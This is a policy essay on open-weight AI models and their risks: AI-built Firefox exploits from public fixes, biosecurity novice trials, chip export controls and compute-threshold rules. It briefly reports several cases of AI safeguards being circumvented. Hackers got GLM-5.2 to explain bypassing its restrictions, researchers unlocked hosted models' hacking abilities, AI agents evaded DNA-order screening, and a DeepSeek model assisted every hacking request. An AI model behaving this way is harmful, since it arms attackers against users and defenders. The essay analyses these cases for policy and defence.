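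Mozilla's experience shows how fast a well-staffed defender can move. After getting access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and Mozilla's improved methods for steering them and filtering out false reports. A small software project might struggle to copy those methods.

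Mythos is a closed model, so this is evidence about restricted access rather than open release. Open-weight models can also help defenders. Axios reports that Z.ai says its GLM models have found over 2,400 flaws. In the ChinaTalk interview *cyber apocalypse now*, Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, argues that AI has so far favored defenders, partly because of such mass repairs. He also expects governments to train open models like GLM and Kimi further and turn them into powerful cyberweapons, a use that does depend on having the weights.

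### The Firefox study

A security fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Mozilla publishes each fix in Firefox's source code before shipping the update that contains it. It describes these fixes as ordinary improvements, but a capable reader can often tell which changes fix security flaws. The time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers is called the *patch gap*.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could take advantage of this gap. The test covered the six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. For each one, the model got that version of Firefox, a few simple tools and whatever information was public on the version's release day (KIberblick, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026). The researchers told it to look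 for fixes that had not shipped yet and let it work without further help for up to 48 hours. To succeed, it had to build a web page that copied a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions, and each cost about $1,000 in computing. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. No provider, including Z.ai, blocked the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but otherwise did what a real attacker would do.

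The $1,000 price excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early experiments and building a realistic offline test environment. An amateur would have to repeat some of that work, though a criminal group could spread the cost over many attacks. The researchers spent about $100,000 more on Google's Chrome without success. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder.

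The study still undermines an assumption behind the low 2024 estimate. Until recently, attacks of this kind took rare expertise or access to a restricted model. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. Less than five months later, GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, was doing similar work. The two success rates aren't comparable, because Anthropic counted individual fixes, while GLM-5.3 could choose the most promising fixes for each version.

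Ament and colleagues don't say whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall. They advise shortening the patch gap by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and by moving them out of testing sooner. Hiding the source code may not be enough to stop attackers. In Anthropic's test, Mythos Preview built complete attacks from 8 of 21 flaws in the core of Windows, whose code Microsoft doesn't publish. Nobody has published a similar test with an open-weight model.

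### How much time the lag buys

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. Fasano and colleagues consider the two similarly strong at building exploits without human help. Defenders therefore had about 140 days to prepare for this ability, slightly longer than the four-month average lag Epoch AI measured for general ability in early 2026.

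Defenders benefit from those 140 days only if they find a flaw, repair it and install the repair before the open model appears. Installation can be fairly quick on well-managed computers. According to SecurityWeek, organizations typically take seven days to push a Windows update to 90% of their devices, and a forced restart typically follows on day 11. Suppose that finding a flaw takes 30 days, and checking and repairing it takes another 60. With 11 days for installation, the total is 101 days, so the organization is safe with 39 days to spare. A hospital that installs updates only once a quarter might need 90 days for installation. Its total would then be 180 days, leaving it exposed for 40 days after the open model appears.

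Organizations often have good reasons for being slow to install updates. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that they may first have to test that an update won't crash their systems, and that many updates require downtime. Most attacks already use known flaws that the victim has not yet patched. For many open-source projects, though, the delay comes before a patch is available, since most of the flaws reported through Project Glasswing still had no known patch in November.

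The lag gives defenders this time only once. After the open model is out, defenders have only days to install each new fix before attackers can build an attack from it. If an attacker needs two days to build the attack and an organization needs 11 days to install the fix, the organization is exposed for nine days. Halving the installation time to five and a half days cuts the exposure by about 60%, to three and a half days. Firefox users can be exposed before they can even install the fix. Mozilla now ships an update every week, so a fix published just after one release waits about seven days for the next, while GLM-5.3 needed at most two days to build an attack.

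Skilled attackers were already quick. Digital Today reports that attacks on two programming tools, Langflow and Marimo, began 20 hours and less than 10 hours, respectively, after their flaws became public. The report doesn't establish that the attackers used AI. If they didn't, an open model mainly increases the number of people who can attack this fast, with the greatest effect on software that experts had not bothered to attack.

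### Why biological defense is slower

Unlike a software patch, a vaccine has to be tested on people, manufactured, and injected into each person. The first Covid-19 vaccines won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was extraordinarily fast, and producing enough for most of the world took much longer. Even eleven months is longer than most measured lags between closed and open models.

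Defenders against pathogens also can't find and fix weaknesses the way software defenders can. Mozilla could run a model on Firefox's code, confirm each flaw on a computer and remove it. A biologist can use a model to propose an antiviral drug, but then has to test it in cells, animals and people. Nobody can rewrite the human immune system to remove its weaknesses in advance. Measures such as protective equipment and better ventilation work against many pathogens, but they cost money in every building. So if a model helps attackers and defenders equally with the thinking, defenders still have more physical work to do.

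The attacker also has to do physical work, which is currently the best reason to doubt that chatbots alone would let a beginner cause a pandemic.

### Trials with novices

AI helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of tests relevant to biosecurity. Some had only the internet, and others could also use several leading models from mid-2025. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with comparable expert scores. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not using them to their full potential.

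Only ten people, none with a science background, answered the written and multiple-choice questions. But an earlier trial by Anthropic points the same way. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, reports that Claude Opus 4 improved participants' results 2.53-fold and the weaker Sonnet 4 1.70-fold.

In a laboratory the effect was much smaller. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks the participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from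 its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Kept a cell culture healthy | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants with AI got further on average and had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

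This result is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The result is better evidence against a very large effect, at least for beginners using the models of mid-2025.

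A modest effect can still matter if many people try. Suppose that a novice without AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing some dangerous project, and that a thousand novices attempt it. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.5%. If AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance rises to 13%. If it makes each attempt 2.6 times as likely to succeed, the top of the plausible range, the chance rises to 23%. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and if the true one is far lower, even a 2.6-fold increase leaves the danger small.

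### What remains outside the model

Laboratory work depends partly on skills that are hard to put into words, such as keeping a culture free of contamination or recognizing unhealthy cells. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for one task, and beginners couldn't always tell when an answer was wrong. In the cell culture task, participants who used AI more didn't do better.

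A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to combine the steps into one project. The model also leaves out screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA, keeping a project secret, and getting hold of materials.

Some of these obstacles may be shrinking. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, cites tests in which AI agents outperformed the typical expert at designing DNA fragments, evading the screening of DNA orders, and automating laboratory work. These tests also measure what models can do, not what people achieve with them. But automated laboratories could eventually make a beginner's lack of manual skill less of an obstacle.

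Neither trial directly measured what open weights add. Nearly 90% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial had little difficulty getting sensitive information from hosted models despite the safeguards, so in mid-2025 an open model of equal ability would have added little for them. Closed developers have since strengthened their protections in biology, which widens the gap between the information people can get from hosted models and from downloaded ones. Meanwhile, open models have roughly caught up with the general ability of the models used in the trials, so anyone can now download a model that provides roughly the help those novices had, without the safeguards.

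### Documented misuse

The clearest documented harm from open weights is the sexual imagery that Kapoor and colleagues describe, including images of children and of adults who never consented. The evidence for other kinds of misuse is much weaker.

In computer security, Axios has reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. Open-source agent software can also run on a closed model, so the attack may not have involved an open model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that some hackers had persuaded GLM-5.2 to explain how to get past its own restrictions. This shows that hackers are interested, but it doesn't establish that anyone has suffered damage.

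Lambert argued in Interconnects on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. The absence of such reports is notable because the model had built working exploits in 50 of 410 test attempts, almost as many as Mythos Preview's 56. Lambert thinks it weakens the case for banning open models. But a month is a short time, and intruders who break in quietly may go unnoticed for longer.

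Hosted models have a longer public record of misuse in hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic could describe the campaign in detail because the attackers used Anthropic's own service. When an attacker runs a downloaded model privately, no developer has a record, and investigators have to infer which model was used from whatever the attacker leaves behind.

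This makes the two records hard to compare. Suppose that criminals carry out 100 attacks with hosted models and 100 with open ones. If providers detect half of the first group, and investigators can identify the model in only 5% of the second, the public will hear about 50 attacks from the first group and five from the second. Hosted models would seem ten times as dangerous, although the true numbers are equal. A lack of reported cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety for open models than for hosted ones.

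Some misuse probably never makes the news because each case is small. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminals to fine-tune open models to run long romance and investment scams with very little human supervision. He wants the debate to move away from denying attackers access. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly predicts that extremists' use of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

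### Predicting the first major attack

A pre-mortem is an exercise in which people imagine that something has already gone wrong and ask what led to it. In October 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* did this for a large cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists. It considers how particular mistakes by AI developers, model distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It describes two hypothetical attacks and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first real one may occur.

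Writing down such predictions in advance is useful because it is easy to fit an explanation to an attack afterwards. People who favor restriction could blame whatever model the attackers used, and people who favor openness could blame poor defenses. But the nine predictions are about how an attack would happen, so they can't be scored until there is one, and a long period without an attack wouldn't settle how likely one was. To learn more about the likelihood before an attack happens, researchers need other measurements, such as more laboratory trials and better records of which models criminals use.

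### Which harms grow with the number of holders

A fairly weak model is good enough for sexual images, scams and propaganda, and the harm grows roughly with the number of people who misuse one. A better model adds some harm by making the results more convincing or by needing less supervision. But people already have the models needed for much of this on their computers, so withholding the next frontier model would prevent little of that harm.

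Attacks through the patch gap require a minimum level of ability, which at least one open model now has for Firefox. More attackers with that ability means more victims, but probably not proportionally more, because many attackers would target the same unpatched computers. How quickly people install patches may matter more than the number of attackers.

Breaking into well-defended systems depends much more on having the best model. If defenders have already searched their software with a stronger model and repaired the flaws they found, an attacker with a model six months older has few easy flaws left to exploit. This protects only systems whose defenders have done that work. A small company's custom software may be no safer than before, and a growing number of attackers can afford to examine it.

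A pandemic would require only one success, so it matters both how capable a model is and how many people have it. At present, laboratory work limits a beginner more than access to a model does. It is less clear how much it limits someone with a biology degree, who can recognize a bad answer and already knows how to handle cells. Hong and colleagues excluded people with more than two weeks of experience in the relevant methods from their trial. No published laboratory trial of comparable size has tested people with some training, or anyone using the models of 2026.

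## Whether governments can control the spread

Governments can try to slow the spread of a dangerous ability by limiting who gets AI chips, who may use a hosted model, or which weights developers may publish. In 2026 the United States tightened its chip rules and briefly cut off access to two hosted models, but did not restrict published weights. China proposed export rules that might one day cover published weights. All of these measures can delay the spread, though often by only weeks or months.

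### What chip controls can delay

The size of a training run depends on how many chips a developer has, how fast they are, how much of that speed the run achieves, and how long the run lasts. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 35% of that speed, 100,000 H200s would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, while 1,000 would need almost 25 years to do the same. Export controls can therefore make it much harder for a country's developers to train the largest models.

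Export controls on chips do much less to limit small-scale inference. A single server with eight large accelerators can run Kimi K3, and no customs service will reliably stop a shipment that small. Controls do limit how many copies of a model a country can run at once, which matters for a government that wants a million agents but hardly at all for a criminal gang.

The earlier estimate of a follower's lag shows roughly how long chip controls could delay one. If the cost of a fixed ability falls fourfold each year and budgets grow 2.4-fold, halving a follower's computing power adds ln(2)/ln(9.6) ≈ 0.31 years to its lag, or just under four months. If the cost falls thirtyfold each year, halving adds about two months. Controls that cut Chinese developers' computing power to a quarter of what it would otherwise be would therefore delay them by roughly four to seven months. That could double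 the time defenders have to prepare, but it wouldn't keep an ability out of China for years.

The size of the gap in computing power between China and the United States is uncertain. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States and was two years behind as a result. Epoch AI's figures on chip sales imply about 14%. Export controls explain only part of the gap. Chinese companies would probably have had fewer chips even without them, because they invest much less. In 2025 the four biggest American technology companies put $350 billion or more into AI, and comparable Chinese companies put in less than $40 billion.

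The US introduced export controls on AI chips in 2022 and later tightened them, but in January 2026 it began considering H200 exports to China case by case (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of export controls pressed staff to approve sales faster. China then limited imports itself. The US had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 H200s each for ByteDance and Tencent, but the companies had to keep most of the chips outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

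Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why, and it left such sales out of its forecast (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

The controls cost American companies sales and give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. By Liang's account, it still takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, but Chinese chips are quickly eroding Nvidia's software advantage. The controls may also encourage open release. Cheung and Wang describe China's support for open weights partly as a response to its shortage of computing power. If they are right, chip controls delay strong Chinese models but make those models more likely to be released for anyone to download.

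### Smuggled and rented chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied that anyone was smuggling the company's most advanced chips into China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed it was happening, as NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules and could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain.

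Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later inspected Megaspeed's data centers. Huang testified that Nvidia got the impression Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

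Huang had strong reasons not to make this admission, so it is good evidence that smuggling happens, but it is little evidence of its scale. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, some of which may have supplied China. If a fifth of that amount did, it would equal the licensed sales of the quarter that ended in October. The committee may learn more from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It authorized a subpoena in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

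The same estimate suggests that even if smuggled chips doubled the computing power available to Chinese developers, the lag would shorten by only two to four months. Nvidia says it has deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips. This may expose large diversions, but it is less likely to stop someone who needs a single server.

Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, mentioned reports of developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against it, which the bureau said was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions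 (BIS, 2026).

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the rule. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s.

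That still allows quite a lot of work. At 35% of their maximum speed, 760 H200s could train a model like DeepSeek-R1 in about six months. A run a hundred times larger would take nearly half a century. A Chinese company might also rent just under the limit from several separate data centers. BIS counts linked data centers together, which makes this difficult for training, where the chips have to exchange data constantly. Renting this way would work much better for inference, because separate sites can serve different customers.

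Most of the burden falls on data centers and chip sellers, which have to find out who ultimately owns their customers. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to American-owned users. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. A customer that hides its ownership well could still evade the rule, since it depends on what the exporter knows.

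### The June order against Anthropic

Chip controls don't stop foreigners from using an American model through a hosted service. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department tried to restrict that access directly. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, could access Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone.

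The letter reportedly followed a warning from another US company. Researchers had found a way to bypass safeguards and access the models' full hacking ability, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and said other models shared them.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, a second letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it to a group of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. The department withdrew the order entirely on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*), after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

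The order was very effective at stopping people from using these two models, and a government could do the same to any closed model within hours. But it only delayed access to particular products, and people could still get the underlying ability from another developer. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while comparable models remained available. Another possible explanation is that the new safeguards addressed the stated reason for the order.

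Nationality was also a poor guide to who was dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to apply it as written, the order would have barred a Canadian hospital's security staff but not an American criminal. The government presumably wanted to keep the models with defenders, and the exemption for organizations that defend critical infrastructure came closer to doing that.

The department's authority to do this is doubtful. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators think it lacks that power now. Mayer Brown thinks this may be the first time the department has treated a model itself, rather than its weights or code, as controlled technology.

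In the government's favor, one law it cited allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Another provision covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, and Mayer Brown grants that the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern a factual basis. But the order covered every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls that breadth unprecedented, although the department often sends chip companies private letters of this kind.

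Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The withdrawal may leave the court with little to decide. If so, the next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty. The November chip rule largely avoids the problem. It requires a licence to send the chip abroad, which is plainly an export, and makes the licence depend on who will use the data center.

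The suspension lasted 18 days, but it may have reduced trust in American companies for much longer. Lawfare reports that the Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls," and that even Palantir, an American defense contractor, encouraged customers to control their own fate by using open-weight models.

### Where controls can still reach open models

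Khawam (2026), a former State Department lawyer, accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Khawam thinks export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints." The best time to apply them is before release, while the weights are still on the developer's machines. Chip controls can delay the next model. After release, a government can still regulate the companies that host the model. This affects most ordinary users of a model as large as K3, but not an attacker who rents a server and loads the weights privately.

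The United States has few laws for controlling the publication of model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but didn't apply to published ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 chip rule formally removed the category for model weights. Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights, and Chinese legal scholars have noticed this too.

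A new licensing law might also face a constitutional challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections regardless. Such protections would probably slow the government down, but a developer can publish weights in an afternoon, and a court can't undo the release if it later sides with the government.

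The administration reviews some frontier models before release. The process is supposed to be voluntary, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that it exempts open-weight models made by American companies. If so, the review skips models that nobody can withdraw once they are released. Few American open models are near the frontier, so the exemption may not matter much yet. The government had not published its framework by mid-October, so it is hard to be sure how the review works. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system and lists which models it covers as an unresolved question.

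### Proposals on Chinese models

By July 2026, US policymakers were discussing whether to ban open-weight models from certain countries or at least require labels showing where models came from. American companies and the large cloud platforms would have to comply with a ban, but criminals could still download the models from abroad. A ban would therefore reduce Chinese developers' sales more than it would reduce misuse.

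Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) calls for better evidence on the risks of Chinese models, so that companies and the government can manage those risks, and for direct action against the developers. It does not propose banning the models. By then, the government's testing center, CAISI, had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models. In one, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

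Testing is cheap, and it can begin before a model's weights are released. UK and US government testers assessed K3 during the eleven days when Moonshot offered it only as a hosted service. They couldn't make Moonshot change anything, but they could warn defenders what K3 would be able to do. Eleven days is too short for most repairs, so the warning would be more useful if testers also used the best closed models to predict what open models would be able to do six months later.

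Acting against Chinese developers would mean stopping chip smuggling, their use of overseas data centers and their distillation of American models. This could slow them by months. It would also make cooperation harder, because the article's stated aim is to "degrade China's AI developers," and Beijing is unlikely to see that as a safety measure.

### China's draft controls

The Chinese government can stop its companies from publishing weights, and has considered it. By early July 2026 the Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release altogether, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

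On 16 October the ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's export controls, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites or apps. This is nearly the reverse of the American order in June, which restricted hosted access. The draft would also exempt technology already public through open releases or academic papers.

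Exporters had to start registering certain transfers on the day the draft appeared. On 22 October an account affiliated with Chinese state television posted that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. The public comment period closed on 15 November, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

The draft's effect on open models depends on how officials use it. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) emphasizes that the draft offers automatic licences for open releases and concludes that Beijing wants oversight more than it wants to stop the spread. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the draft as a sign that China may be moving away from its long support for open weights. Both readings are reasonable, because an automatic licence doesn't delay a release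 but does create a procedure that officials could later make slower or stricter for particular models.

Chinese scholars have already suggested which AI technology to restrict. At a roundtable organized by China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers would only have to file paperwork for basic technology. Frontier technology would require a security assessment and face real export controls. Developers would generally have to keep the technology most important to national security closed. Huang Li would bar the publication of any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Taken literally, Huang's rule would have kept Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3.

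Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, doubts that Beijing will restrict open models out of fear of domestic dissidents, because it already monitors the internet closely. He thinks a serious cyberattack, or proof that a model could help create a pathogen, might prompt Beijing to act, though officials might require better safeguards instead of closing the models. He also says China has time to wait, because its best open models are about six months behind American models and officials may expect American companies to encounter any new danger first.

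That approach works only if the danger becomes obvious within those six months and officials act on it quickly. The danger might stay hidden if an American company keeps an incident secret, or if criminals don't use a new ability until the weights are public. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing large models changes little, because few people have the computing power to threaten China with them. The Firefox study gives good reason to doubt this, since GLM-5.3 needed only about $1,000 of computing for each attack.

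If China did stop releasing its best models openly, the immediate gain would probably be about three months, the gap between those models and Amazon's Ergo. China would lose the foreign users, goodwill and outside improvements that its models now attract, and everyone else would lose many of the best models they can run themselves.

### Rules triggered by training compute

A law that covered every model would burden the developers of thousands of harmless ones, so legislators look for a simple way to identify the models that might be dangerous. Many use training compute, because developers can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the finished model, and because using it requires no judgment about which abilities are dangerous.

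The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some duties, mainly the duty to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers of open models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP have the same duties as developers of closed models, but the Act doesn't forbid them from publishing the weights. The Act's testing requirement suits open models fairly well because developers can test before release. Its requirement to protect a model against theft has little effect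 once anyone can download the model.

A model like K3, which uses about 104 billion weights for each token, would cross the European threshold after roughly 16 trillion tokens of training. DeepSeek-R1, at an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the largest K2-Horizon model, at about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its main training stage, both fall below it.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as the compute needed to train a model with a given ability falls. Suppose that a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in what is then the world's largest training run. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for that ability by a factor of 2.8 each year, while the largest run grows fivefold. The table compares a threshold fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP with one that regulators keep at a fifth of the largest run.

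| Years after the ability appears | Largest training run | Compute needed for the ability | Fixed line | Rising line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

After about 19 months, a developer can build a model with the dangerous ability while staying under the fixed line. By then the line also covers many models nowhere near the frontier, so regulators spend more of their time on ordinary products. The rising line avoids that burden, but a developer can build a model with the ability under it after only about seven months. The rising line therefore works for a rule about whatever is newest and most uncertain, but fails for a rule about a specific danger such as help with making smallpox.

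Regulators could instead lower the compute threshold each year to keep up with better algorithms. Within about four years, a threshold that started at 10²⁵ FLOP would fall to roughly the size of GPT-3's 2020 training run, which many universities could now afford. This is essentially Toner's objection to permanent nonproliferation.

Compute is also a poor measure of what a developer does late in training. A threshold based on total compute might treat GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which share a base model, as nearly identical, although GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking. Distillation causes a similar problem.

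The AI Act partly addresses this by treating its compute threshold as a presumption. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, change the threshold, or accept a developer's evidence that a larger model is safe enough. Compute then serves as an easy first filter, and the difficult cases depend on tests of the model itself. The weakness is that somebody has to notice a dangerous small model and test it before its developer publishes the weights.

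### Why one country's restraint achieves little

A country that forbids publication of a model, like a company that withholds one, delays the spread of its abilities only until somebody else publishes an equal model. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability, and a Chinese developer would publish an equal model six months later, an American developer after eight months, and a developer in some other country after twenty. If only the United States forbids publication, the ability still becomes publicly available after six months. A ban by China alone would delay this by two months, and bans by both countries would delay it by fourteen.

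Each government therefore has little reason to act alone but much more reason to act with others. A country that restrains its companies also loses users and influence to whoever keeps publishing models. China now matters more for open weights because its developers publish most of the strongest open models, while the United States has more influence over chips and closed models.

AsiaOne reports that in September 2026 the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. They had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. China's Commerce Ministry said that its draft was partly meant to prevent the misuse of AI that can write and modify malicious software on its own. American officials share this concern, so the two sides might at least agree on which hacking abilities a model must not have when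 its developer publishes it.

Such an agreement would be easier to monitor than a limit on secret training, because everyone can see when a developer publishes a model. But by then it is too late to enforce the agreement, so the two countries would have to trust tests done before release. The Wire China warns that officials still lack reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, and that a model that passes a badly designed test would spread around the world. Each side would also have to let the other check its tests without revealing how it trains its models or which flaws it knows they have.

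An agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the problem for a while, since the two countries produced nearly all of the significant new models in 2025. By the earlier estimate, a developer elsewhere with a hundredth of the leader's budget would need about one to two years to match a new ability. The agreement might therefore extend the delay from several months to more than a year, but not indefinitely. The estimate assumes that nobody steals or leaks the unpublished weights in the meantime, and a longer delay leaves more time for theft.
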